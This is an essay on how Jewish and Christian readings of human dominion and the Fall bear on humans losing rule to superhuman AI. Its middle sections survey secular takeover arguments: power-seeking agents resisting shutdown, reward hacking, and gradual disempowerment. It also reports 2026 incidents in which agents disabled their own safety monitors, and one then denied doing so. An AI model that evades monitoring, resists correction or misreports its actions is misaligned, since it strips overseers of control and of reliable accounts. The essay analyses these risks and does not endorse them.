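# Theological readings of humans displaced from rule by superhuman AI

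## Human dominion and what would count as losing it

Judaism and Christianity share a creation story, in the first chapter of Genesis, in which God makes human beings and gives them authority over the other living creatures, which theologians call dominion. Islam has a related office, that of the khalifa, or deputy. For most of history, the possible loss of such authority interested mainly preachers and commentators, since no other creature on earth could govern anything. Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at most of the work of running a society, would change that. Humans could come under the rule of something they had made. Theologians, church bodies and the founders of a few new religious movements have begun to ask what the old texts imply about such a displacement.

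Secular writers on AI mostly ask whether displacement will happen and how much harm it would do. A believer who holds that humans rule by God's grant must also ask on what terms God gave that authority, whether anyone else may hold it, and who is to blame if humans lose it.

### The order in Genesis 1 and Psalm 8

The biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton (1994), in *The Liberating Image?*, translates the opening of Genesis 1:26 as "Let us make humanity in our image, according to our likeness." Humans are to rule the fish, the birds, the livestock, the whole earth and everything that moves on it. In verse 27 God makes them, male and female, and in verse 28 God blesses them and tells them to multiply, fill the earth, subdue it and rule the animals. The grant was narrower than it sounds, because in the next two verses God gives plants as food to humans and animals alike. The rabbis inferred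 that Adam had no permission to eat meat for pleasure, which was first given to Noah after the Flood.

So God is at the top of this order, the other creatures are at the bottom, and humans are between them as vice-regents, who rule on God's behalf and answer to God. Genesis 1 has little about this accountability. A rabbinic commentary on Ecclesiastes, quoted in Chaim Sabato's *The Image of God*, is more direct. In it, God shows the first human how good the works of creation are and adds, "Make sure you do not destroy my world!"

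Psalm 8 is the other main text. The poet wonders why God should be mindful of humans, yet God has made them "little less than elohim" and put all things under their feet. The Hebrew word elohim can mean God or, as the ancient Greek translators took it, angels. Middleton thinks the choice hardly matters, because humans receive a royal and godlike standing on either translation. It matters somewhat more for the question of superhuman AI, because if the word means angels, the psalm already has a place for minds above humans that do not rule the earth in their place. The same idea appears in the New Testament letter to the Hebrews.

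These texts give human dominion less biblical support than their later fame suggests. The Hebrew Bible has only three explicit references to humans as God's image, all in the first nine chapters of Genesis. Not every biblical writer ranked the creatures this way, either. Noegel (2019), in *From Ape to Zebra*, argues that earlier texts treated wild animals as numinous creatures with closer ties to the divine world than to humans. On this account, the writers lowered the rank of all animals, wild and domesticated, during and after the Babylonian exile of the sixth century BC.

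### The royal reading of the image

For most of Christian history, theologians looked for the "image of God" inside the person, in reason, conscience or an immortal soul. The medieval Jewish commentator Rashi similarly explained the word "likeness" as the power to comprehend and discern. The royal reading instead takes the image to be, in Middleton's words, "the royal function or office of human beings as God's representatives and agents". Middleton described a virtual consensus for this reading among Old Testament scholars by 1994, with a few important dissenters such as Claus Westermann. Earlier versions appear in the work of the tenth-century Jewish scholar Saadya and in a dissenting Protestant catechism of 1605, but modern support for it began with two German-language scholars, in 1898 and 1915.

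The case for linking the image of God to rule is partly grammatical. According to a translators' note to the NET Bible, reproduced by Biblia, the verb form after "let us make" expresses purpose or result, meaning that God gives humans the image so that they might rule. Middleton (2015), in *Image of God*, also finds this link in the verse's syntax. The setting supports it too, since God in Genesis 1 acts as a king who creates by decree and seems to address a heavenly court with the words "let us".

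The vocabulary supports the same reading. The Hebrew word for "image", tselem, often means an idol, a statue that makes a god visible in a particular place. The inscription on a ninth-century BC statue found in Syria refers to the statue with words closely related to the Hebrew for both "image" and "likeness". Egyptian and Mesopotamian texts also call particular kings the image of particular gods. Middleton grants that there are only about half a dozen Mesopotamian examples, but they come from the relevant region, and the latest date from the century of the exile.

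Middleton adds a political argument, though he presents its details as his own view rather than the consensus. In the Enuma Elish, the Babylonian creation epic, the gods execute a rebel and make humans from his blood to do the lower gods' menial work. Mesopotamian texts reserve the title of a god's image for particular kings and, in one case, a priest. Judean exiles in Babylon would have lived under that ideology, and on Middleton's dating, Genesis 1 answered it by giving the king's title to everybody. In a later essay, *Created in God's Image*, Middleton stresses how ordinary the resulting rule is. Dominion over animals amounts to husbandry, so a woman who keeps goats exercises it as much as a monarch does.

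Theologians have attacked the royal reading on moral grounds, arguing that it justifies patriarchy or environmental destruction. Middleton replied that humans undoubtedly have power over their surroundings, so the only open question is how they organise and use it. The premise that humans have this power seemed secure in 1994, but superhuman AI puts it in doubt.

### A pun on ruling and sinking

The idea that humans might lose their place already appears in Genesis Rabbah, a collection of midrash (early rabbinic interpretation of the Hebrew Bible) that editors in Palestine compiled around the fifth century. Passage 8:12 uses a pun to express it.

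In Genesis 1:26, the Hebrew for "and let them rule" is *ve-yirdu*. Ancient scribes wrote Hebrew without vowels, so the word looks the same as "and" followed by *yeredu*, "they will go down", which comes from a different root. The reader decides which vowels to supply. In the version in Sefaria's *Being Responsible for the Earth or Watching it Fall*, Rabbi Hanina says that humans rule if they merit it and fall if they do not. Rabbi Yaakov of Kefar Hanin similarly says that those who fulfil "in our image, in our likeness" will rule and those who do not will fall.

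The passage ends by saying that whoever is in God's image should come and rule whoever is not. The translators disagree about who is ruled. Notes to the first version on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, identify the ruled as the animals. Another translation on Sefaria, by Rabbi Yonatan Neril, adds "wicked people and animals" in brackets. The Hebrew has neither phrase, and the difference is large because Neril's wording would set some humans over others.

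Rashi, who wrote in France in the late eleventh century, brought the pun to far more readers, because printers put his commentary on the page of almost every edition of the Hebrew Bible. He also made the fall a reversal of rule. In Genesis Rabbah the unworthy only fall, which Sefaria's note explains as becoming prey, and being eaten by an animal is different from being ruled by it. Rashi, in the translation in Sefaria's *Some Jewish Texts on Gen 1:26-30*, writes that the unworthy person sinks below the animals "and the beast will rule over him".

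Other passages in Genesis Rabbah also treat human rank as changeable. In 8:1, as translated by Reconstructing Judaism (2022), a person with merit is told that he came before the angels, and a person without merit is told that the fly, the mosquito and the worm came before him. In chapter 34, when God blesses Noah after the Flood, "fear and dread were restored, but dominion was not restored" (Sefaria, *Bereshit Rabbah 34*). The translators' note explains that the animals stopped submitting to humans when God decreed the Flood, and that humans regained dominion only under King Solomon. The rabbis could thus imagine humans living without dominion for many generations. In the same chapter, Rabbi Akiva teaches that a murderer diminishes God's image, based on a verse that God speaks to Noah while humans lack dominion. Nobody in the chapter draws the conclusion, but together the two teachings imply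 that humans can keep God's image while lacking dominion.

None of this supports much of a forecast about AI. God made the beasts of the midrash, whereas humans make AI, and the beasts gain power over humans when humans sink, without taking over any of the work of governing. The serpent in Genesis 3 is a closer parallel, because humans there obey a creature from the realm they were to rule. Rashi also writes in the singular, about a worthy or unworthy person, so it is a stretch to read him as predicting the fate of a species. The reading also relies on a pun, which is a preacher's device. The plain sense of the verb in verse 28 can only be "rule", because it follows "subdue".

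The larger difficulty is that the rabbis had moral merit in mind, and superhuman AI would outperform the just and the unjust alike. Even a morally good society could find that machines ran its hospitals better than it did. One might reply that the test of merit comes earlier, when people decide whether to build such systems and how much to hand over to them. That is a fair use of the midrash, but it places the fall in a human choice made before any contest with the machine. Still, the rabbis did not read God's grant of rule as a guarantee, so the argument that AI cannot displace humans because Genesis 1 gives humans the rule conflicts with a very old reading of the text.

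### Whether the image lies in the work or in the appointment

Marius Dorobantu, a theologian in Amsterdam, gave an early and clear statement of how AI challenges the royal reading, which many theologians call the functional interpretation, in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). After Darwin, biologists found in other animals, at least in rudimentary form, most of the mental capacities that theologians had thought unique to humans. Theologians then located the image of God in what humans do, or in their relationships, rather than in what they have. Locating it in what humans do seemed safe because no animal comes near human control over the earth, but a machine might. Dorobantu asks what would follow if robots became better than humans at ruling the world. Should they not then count as images of God, perhaps more than humans do?

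The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. To be the image of God is to rule the other creatures on God's behalf.
2. Whoever does this work better is, to that extent, a better image of God.
3. AI could come to do this work better than humans.
4. So AI could become a better image of God than humans are.

Dorobantu defends the third step partly by pointing to how badly humans have done, citing industrial farming and global warming. A machine would not have to be very good to improve on that record. In 2022, Dorobantu treated this as a hypothesis about AI that did not yet exist.

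The second step, however, is the weak one, because it follows from the first only if "rule on God's behalf" describes performing a task. The phrase may instead describe an appointment, which does not pass to whoever would do the job best. A bystander who directs traffic more skilfully than the police officer at the junction does not become a police officer. Dorobantu's own summary of the functional interpretation includes both ideas, locating human specialness in God's election of humans as well as in the task. The NET Bible's translators also allow for both, writing that the image gives humans "the capacity and/or authority" to rule.

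The ancient evidence gives some support to the idea that humans rule by appointment. David Clines wrote in 1968, in a passage included in Biblical eLearning's notes on his *The Image of God in Man*, that humans exist "to deputize in the created world for the transcendent God". A deputy needs someone to appoint him. Walter Brueggemann, quoted in *"Image of God" as eco-theological premise?*, compares humans to the statues that a king sets up where he cannot be present himself. Such a statue governs nothing. It represents the king's claim because he put it there, and a finer statue from another workshop would not. A rabbinic parable, also on Sefaria, makes a similar comparison. When subjects overturn a king's statues and devalue his coins, they diminish his likeness, and bloodshed does the same to God's. The damage insults the king, but it does not show that the statue had no right to stand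 there.

But the other ancient model, the living king as a god's image, supports the opposite conclusion, because those kings governed and governing was the point of the title.

Objections from disability theology also bear on the choice. Lumbreras (2022) reports in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* that critics complain the functional view seems to leave people who cannot perform the function with less than a full share in the image. The argument about AI has the same structure, except that all humans fall short of the standard of performance, not just some. A theologian who replies to the critics that the image rests on God's appointment, whatever a person can do, has also answered Dorobantu's question about robots. The disability objection therefore seems a good reason to prefer appointment, even apart from AI.

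If humans hold their office by appointment alone, they would hold it just as securely in a world where machines made every decision. "Let them rule" would then be an honorary title, because work such as tending goats would still need doing but no human would do it. Appointment protects human worth but does not keep humans in government, so a believer who wants them to go on governing must also claim that the appointment carries a duty to do the work.

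In his *Guide for the Perplexed*, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides denies that God created humans so that they would rule. He reads "have dominion" as a description of the nature God gave them, just as "to rule by day" describes the nature of the sun. On his view, humans who no longer ruled would not have lost the reason for their existence, but they would be living at odds with their nature.

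Dorobantu offers another answer, drawing on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae. The article describes the human task as priestly: humans are to raise the world up to God, in a relationship of love, until it becomes transparent between creature and creator. Better management of the planet would not accomplish that. Dorobantu adds that humans resemble God in their vulnerability, and doubts that a machine that has backup copies of itself and decides by cold calculation could enter relationships of the human kind. That doubt is a guess about how AI will turn out. The appeal to priesthood is stronger, and it has some support in the royal reading, because Middleton connects Genesis 1 with the "kingdom of priests" in Exodus 19. But it concedes a lot to AI. Dorobantu wants theologians to put less weight on the historical side of dominion, "where AI may indeed outmatch us", and that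 side includes rule over the fish, the birds and the cattle. Someone could therefore accept the whole answer and have no remaining objection to government by AI.

Dorobantu's *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* asks again whether AI would be in the image of God. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's page on Dorobantu lists a book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Image of God*, as in press with Cambridge University Press. Ximian Xu's *The Digitalised Image of God* draws a radical distinction between the image of God and the image of humans. Xu's more recent *The Imago Dei* (2026) proposes that the image is both a sign of the story between God and humans and a spur to ethical conduct, so neither standing nor performance fully accounts for it.

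Xu's distinction helps show when using AI in government would displace humans from rule. If AI is an image of its makers, whatever authority it has comes from humans, as a minister's comes from a regent, and regents may appoint ministers. Lumbreras even suggests that AI that helped people make wiser decisions would make them better bearers of God's image on the functional view. So even heavy use of AI in government is not yet displacement, because humans lose dominion when they can no longer direct or dismiss the AI.

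### Usurpation, abdication and overreach

Displacing humans from rule can be wrong in itself only if the office of ruling is distinct from the ability to rule. If authority simply belongs to the most capable, AI rightfully governs once it governs better, and humans have no grounds for complaint. But if humans hold an office, they keep their claim to it even after AI surpasses them, and how they came to stop ruling matters.

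Usurpation is displacement in which another takes authority that belongs to humans. For example, an AI system that runs a power grid might lock out engineers who try to shut it down, and keep operating. Dorobantu mentions this scenario, the "violent rebellion" of the films, but thinks a quieter route is more likely.

Abdication is displacement in which humans give up authority they were charged to keep, rather than having it seized. Dorobantu observes that algorithms already influence how much a bank will lend and which medical procedure a patient chooses, and that people who dislike this in principle accept it for convenience. A bank's managers abdicate in a small way when they stop reviewing the algorithm's refusals and let the staff who could have done so leave. Unlike in ordinary delegation, they could no longer take the decisions back if they wanted to.

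Overreach is displacement that follows when humans grasp at power beyond their place. Genesis Rabbah gives the example of the generation of the Flood, who sowed once in forty years, tore up cedars as they walked, and felt a lion's bite no more than the loss of a hair. So much power and comfort made them haughty, as the translators explain, and they rebelled against God. After the Flood was decreed, the animals stopped submitting to them. Humans lost their dominion because they reached beyond it, not because the animals plotted to take it or because humans handed it over.

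Real cases may mix the three. People might build a system out of ambition, hand it control out of convenience, and then find that it will not give control back. Blame would then be hard to assign, especially for the last stage, because it is unclear whether a machine can be guilty of taking something. In Genesis 9:5, God tells Noah that he will demand an account of human blood "from every beast", as though animals too could answer for a killing. One interpretation in Genesis Rabbah applies the words instead to a person who hands someone over to a wild beast.

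## The secular arguments about losing control to AI

The secular case that humans could end up under the rule of AI comes in two versions. In one, an AI system takes power despite human attempts to stop it. In the other, people lose their influence step by step, without a takeover, because companies, governments and audiences no longer need them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups both versions under the "extinction doctrine" and sets two rival views beside it. Some experts expect the first country or company with superhuman AI to keep control of it and dominate everyone else. Others expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the state.

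### What it means to have control

Writers who warn of losing control usually mean control of the AI itself, which is lost when humans can no longer correct, stop or direct it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this leaves out what people want control for. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably. Controlling one thing also may not achieve the goal it serves, since a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

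On their account, whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals, and needs a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety, and subordinates whose goals fit well enough with their own. AI can damage any of these. Police who rely on biased facial recognition get bad information, and people who lean on AI for years may lose their skill at making decisions. In the Netherlands, AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud, which was not what the state wanted from it. If a court receives more AI-made fake evidence than it can handle, the judges lose control of their work even though no AI has gained control.

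Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to somebody in particular, at a particular level, so a company's owners can keep it while everyone else loses it. Their definition fits a sovereign better than a vice-regent, since a vice-regent does not choose the highest goals. But a vice-regent still needs to be able to see, decide and act in order to rule.

### A capable system that resists correction

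The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known version of the argument for sudden loss of control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out as six premises about the world by 2070, roughly as follows.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
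3. Aligned agents, whose goals fit what people want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale up until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Critics have disputed nearly all of these premises. Some doubt that anyone could build, by 2070, systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. Others deny the last premise because our replacements might be wiser than we are. Believing that God appointed humans to rule gives a person a reason to accept that premise, though Carlsmith's argument does not use this reason. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third and fourth premises.

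The case for the third starts from the fact that developers can reward only what they can specify. Researchers once rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Developers may also fail to notice a bad goal, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a misaligned agent could gain by hiding its aims. Intelligence would not correct the goal either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals.

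The case for the fourth is that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. If somebody switches an agent off, it cannot fetch the coffee, and if somebody rewrites its goals, it will not achieve the ones it has now. Whatever its goals are, it therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and correction, and to acquire resources. It does not need to resent its makers or even to be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that it does as a common misconception. If that is right, an AI could usurp human rule without being aware of anything.

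Thorstad objects that agents will not necessarily pursue power just because it is useful. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, out of concern for other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that agents would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

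Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put power-seeking on a mathematical footing. They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might care about, weighted by how likely each is. The formula therefore measures how able the agent is to get whatever it wants in the future.

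Turner and colleagues' main result is a counting argument. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of five states, one of which is being switched off. If five different rewards are shuffled among the states at random, being switched off gets the highest reward only one time in five, so most possible rewards favour staying on. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

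Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. By the same counting, most agents would enter this network and never leave. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Besides, an agent acts on the goals it has, not on a shuffled version of them. I see no easy way to defend the counting argument against these objections, although Dreamland does not show that real agents would be safe.

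Tarsney defends a more modest claim. If we know nothing about an agent's goals and treat them as random, power is useful for most of the goals it could have. But we often can't tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its goals, and in those cases the result is little help in predicting what it will do. The result is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so the argument would be strongest for AI that people had already given much of the work of government.

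Thorstad also doubts that misalignment would be severe enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act, because an agent can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a task.

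By December 2026 there is better evidence about how AI agents behave. According to Amadori and colleagues, the evaluator METR found that AI could complete 30-second tasks on its own in March 2023 and 15-minute tasks by February 2025. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also exceed their instructions. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3, 2026, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that one agent afterwards denied what it had done. OpenAI has not determined whether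 the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Overzealousness could explain switching off the alerts, but it does not easily explain a false denial. Neither agent was seeking power over humanity, but both weakened the monitoring that people would use to detect an agent that was.

These incidents support the claim that agents can escape supervision, but they neither support nor weaken the fifth premise, about scale. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

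### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument that does not assume that AI seeks power. They published it in January 2025 and presented a version, *Position* (2025), at a machine-learning conference that July. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems could run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

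In the economy, firms need workers and must pay them. Workers spend their wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to make it. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and the power that came from being able to refuse to work. Managers would then face pressure to hand decisions to AI too, since a firm that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't.

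Culture has also depended on people to create it and pass it on. Ideas that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to disappear along with those followers. Once AI produces most of the culture and does most of the work, that check weakens, because harmful ideas can spread without ruining the economy they depend on.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. An AI-run bureaucracy might be more efficient than a human one and much less answerable to the public. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI would pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. A company that profits from compulsive use of its app, for instance, would get better at causing it.

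Losses of human control in one system speed up losses in the others. People who lose their jobs normally turn to politics for help. But the owners of AI would have more money to spend on lobbying, and AI-made media might have persuaded many voters that handing more work to AI is sensible. New laws could then favour further automation, which would cost more people their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible. It could happen without anyone wanting it. The same is true in the French thinker Jacques Ellul's much older account of technique, his word for all methods chosen for efficiency.

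### A state that no longer lives on wages

If a state raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue by taxing wages and what wage earners buy, even a cynical finance minister has reasons to look after the population. Illness and emigration cost the treasury money, and a school pays for itself when its pupils grow up and earn.

Now suppose AI takes over most work and 80 units come instead from a few companies that run data centres. The constitution is unchanged, and elections still take place. But an epidemic now does little damage to revenue, while a power cut at a data centre does a lot. When electricity runs short, the minister has a financial reason to supply the data centre before the town next to it. A general strike no longer stops production. If AI also does the work of the police and the army, there is no officer to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

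Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison gives the argument some evidence from history but does not show that such a state must turn against its people. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. But it still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to run it, so it has not gone through the whole change the argument describes.

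David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview that Wilbin wrote up, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud expects that citizens who could not contribute economically would have only activism left, and would demand a larger share of what AI produces. Democracies that tolerated this might be at a disadvantage against governments that restricted civil liberties.

### Who would lose, and whether anyone would resist

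An online critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of this but disputes who would lose. Wages may disappear, but humans would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. States could tax AI systems' income at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films and ideas found a market. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and if their AI were truthful, it would warn them in time. On this view, a more likely result is that a few people hold extreme power over the rest. The critique's rough guess is that well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely to disempower all humans than either that result or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is to occur.

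If the critique is right, most people would lose their share in dominion to other people rather than to machines. A few people who ruled everyone else through AI would keep for themselves the royal office that, on Middleton's reading, belongs to everybody.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is safe only while the state enforces it. A worker who loses a pension fund can earn more money, but someone who can no longer earn can't replace the loss. Income can also belong to a person in name only. The British tax office still collects revenue for His Majesty, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the example also counts against the argument, because English kings lost power partly by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country.

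Defenders also doubt that the people at the top of a state control it, since officeholders often serve the institution more than it serves them. AI that worked for the institution could therefore leave its human head with only a formal role. This is plausible for a minister who relies on AI advice and cannot check it. The argument is weaker for a head of government, because it is unclear why one who saw this happening could not have the AI's instructions changed.

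The critique's other main objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might get them more of what they want. The AI would still be serving human interests, so this falls short of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. In Chin and colleagues' terms, humans might keep getting their goals met, but they would have control only if they also kept setting those goals. Someone who thinks humans have a duty to do the work of ruling would object even if the results were excellent.

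A slow process also gives people time to respond, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the whole approach of Kulveit and colleagues for overlooking this. They describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow them down, Jedlička argues, as if a society would move towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Fear of advanced AI might itself cause a rupture, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

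Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but the argument about gradual disempowerment gives a reason why their resistance might fail. Strikes and tax revolts work only while employers need the strikers' labor and governments need the protesters' taxes, so people would have to resist early, when their losses still looked small.

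## The Fall as obedience to a creature humans were meant to rule

In Genesis 3, a serpent questions a woman about a rule God has set, she and her husband break it, and God drives them out of Eden. Christians call this the Fall and usually retell it as a story of disobedience to God. It also concerns rank, because the humans believe the serpent over God, even though God had told them to rule the animals.

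### What happens in the garden

God has let the couple eat from every tree except the tree of knowledge of good and bad, and has warned that eating from it brings death. The serpent, "the shrewdest of all the wild beasts" in the translation on Sefaria, asks the woman whether God really forbade all the trees. She corrects it, and the serpent replies that they will not die, and that God knows the fruit would make them like divine beings. The woman sees that the tree is good for eating and "desirable as a source of wisdom". She eats, and so does her husband.

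God then questions the man, who blames the woman, and the woman, who says the serpent tricked her. God does not question the serpent, but condemns it to crawl on its belly and eat dirt. The woman will suffer in childbirth, the man will have to farm hard ground for his bread, and both must leave the garden.

The words "wild beasts" place the serpent among the animals that God brought to the man to name in Genesis 2. *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?*, by the blogger dr2mccoy (2026), quotes two commentators, Hamilton and Ellison, who treat this naming as the first act of human rule. Naming doesn't always imply authority, since the slave Hagar names God in Genesis 16, but that reading fits here.

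### Yielding to a usurper, and refusing to judge one

The American Old Testament scholar Meredith Kline (2012), in *Prologue, Lecture 21*, argues that the humans had failed before anyone touched the fruit. They were responsible for ruling the animals, yet they did not object when one was "acting like he was the peer, the equal or even the superior". Kline believes that Satan spoke through a real serpent, but that Adam still had authority over the speaker because God had also given him the right to judge angelic beings. Adam should therefore have condemned the intruder and handed him over to God. In a written commentary that dr2mccoy quotes, Kline says that the woman, by debating with the serpent, "yielded to the usurped authority of Satan".

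Usurpation in this sense needs no force. The serpent acts as if it were entitled to an opinion on God's rules, and it gains the standing of an authority when a human answers it as one. Kline calls the eating an anticlimax, which is hard to reconcile with God's own questions, since they are about the eating. Kline also counts the serpent's approach to the woman as a breach of rank because it bypassed her husband. But a husband's rule over his wife first appears in Genesis 3:16, among the consequences of eating, so Kline has brought at least one of these ranks to the story from elsewhere.

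Peter Leithart, a Protestant theologian, places more of the blame on Adam. In *Adam and the Dragon*, published in First Things, he argues that when the serpent, which he calls a dragon, began tempting Adam's wife, Adam should have crushed its head, as Christians believe Christ later did. Keeping the world unfallen therefore depended on Adam's willingness to kill. Adam instead spared the serpent and ate from what Leithart calls the tree of judgment. Leithart describes this as both pride and sloth, because Adam grasped at kingly power while refusing to use what he already had.

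In this version, the serpent can usurp Adam's office only because Adam abdicates it by declining to judge the serpent. A creature that only talks cannot take an office from a holder who defends it. Adam also usurps when he reaches for the tree, and because he robs God, he overreaches too. He could have gained practice in judgment by judging the serpent, but he reached instead for fruit that offered a judge's wisdom without that practice. Jonathan Barlow, in *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, similarly describes the sin in Eden as seizing a wisdom for rule that God gives only with maturity.

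Leithart's reading works best if Adam was there to hear the serpent. The Hebrew gives his presence a little support, because the woman gives fruit to her husband "with her" and the serpent's "you" is plural. But God never tells Adam to kill anything and never accuses him of letting the serpent live.

### Whether Genesis says that humans and animals changed places

Interpreters infer that the humans obeyed a creature they were meant to rule, because God had put the animals under humans, the serpent was an animal, and the humans followed it. Genesis 3 does not state this. God charges the man with doing as his wife said, and the only rule the chapter describes is the husband's over his wife.

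Reading the Fall as obedience to a creature humans were meant to rule is reasonable, but scholars have disputed most of its premises. Many assign Genesis 1 and Genesis 2–3 to different writers, and in the second story the man names the animals but is not told to rule them. The Aquila Report's *Snake or Seraph* argues that the Hebrew of 3:1 may set the serpent apart from the wild animals. In that case the humans deferred to a fallen angel, which would reverse the intended order only if Kline is right that Adam could judge angels.

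The German scholar Gerhard von Rad, in an extract published by Olive Tree, has no doubt that the serpent is an animal, but calls its part in the story "almost incidental". He thinks the narrator wants to shift as little guilt as possible away from the humans. Richard Hess holds that the sins in these chapters leave human dominion unaltered. The rabbis of Genesis Rabbah, who pun on ruling and sinking, would not have accepted that so easily.

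The serpent also gains very little. In the text, God banishes the humans and the serpent ends up in the dust, though Rochford, in *Genesis 3*, writes that the humans should have thrown the serpent out of the garden, "but instead, the Serpent throws them out". If the serpent ruled the humans at all, its rule lasted only until they had eaten the fruit. The theologian Geerhardus Vos, whom SharperIron quotes, writes that by trusting the serpent, Eve "put Satan in the place of God". On that description, the serpent took mainly God's authority rather than the humans'.

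### A wise serpent

Kline and Leithart both assume that the serpent was hostile. Nicholas Ansell (2001), in *The Call of Wisdom/The Voice of the Serpent*, rejects this assumption and believes his interpretation is new. The Hebrew word for "shrewd", *arum*, often describes a desirable prudence in Proverbs, and Ansell finds only two clearly negative uses in the Old Testament, both in Job. God later confirms the serpent's claim that the fruit would make humans like divine beings, and the serpent never suggests that they eat it. God also does not ask about the serpent's motives, which would be strange if it were a rebel angel.

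In Ansell's reading, the serpent began as a wise creature, and talking to it was no sin. The humans went wrong when they treated it as an "autonomous source of revelation" and stopped weighing what it told them against what God had told them. They still failed to rule the serpent, but ruling it would have meant listening to its advice and judging that advice by what God had said.

Ansell's best parallel is the bronze serpent that Moses made at God's command. Israelites who looked at it recovered from snakebite. Centuries later their descendants were burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah broke it up. The people's worship had turned a useful object into a harmful one. Ansell calls this idolatry, and says that through it humans have given the creation they should have ruled "the power to rule over us".

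The argument is ingenious but not wholly convincing. Intertextual Bible notes that readers generally take *arum* negatively in this verse, although the ancient Greek translators chose a word with a positive sense. Von Rad points out that the serpent's first question distorts God's command. Ansell also treats the serpent, like the cursed ground, as a victim of human sin. But God curses the ground because of Adam and the serpent for its own act ("because you did this").

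Even so, Ansell's account of the human mistake does not depend on the serpent being innocent. If the mistake lay in how the humans used the advice, they could have made it even with a truthful adviser. Kline's serpent resembles the misaligned agent in the secular arguments, while Ansell's is closer to the helpful systems in the argument about gradual disempowerment.

### The serpent and an AI adviser

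Humans made the bronze serpent, as they make AI, but God made the serpent in Eden. The grant of rule in Genesis 1 covers living creatures and does not mention artefacts. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, extends the text by arguing from responsibility over animals to responsibility "over what we create". This extension is easy to defend, because people usually have more control over things they make than over things they find, and deserve more of the blame for them. A company that believed its own faulty model would therefore have a weaker excuse than the woman, who could say that the serpent duped her.

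Like an AI adviser, the serpent gives no orders. Von Rad observes that it "speaks no summons" and only supplies the stimulus for a free decision, so "obedience" only loosely describes what the humans did. The comparison does not fit AI agents, because they can act themselves. The OpenAI agents that disabled their monitoring did not have to persuade anyone to do it, whereas the serpent never picks the fruit.

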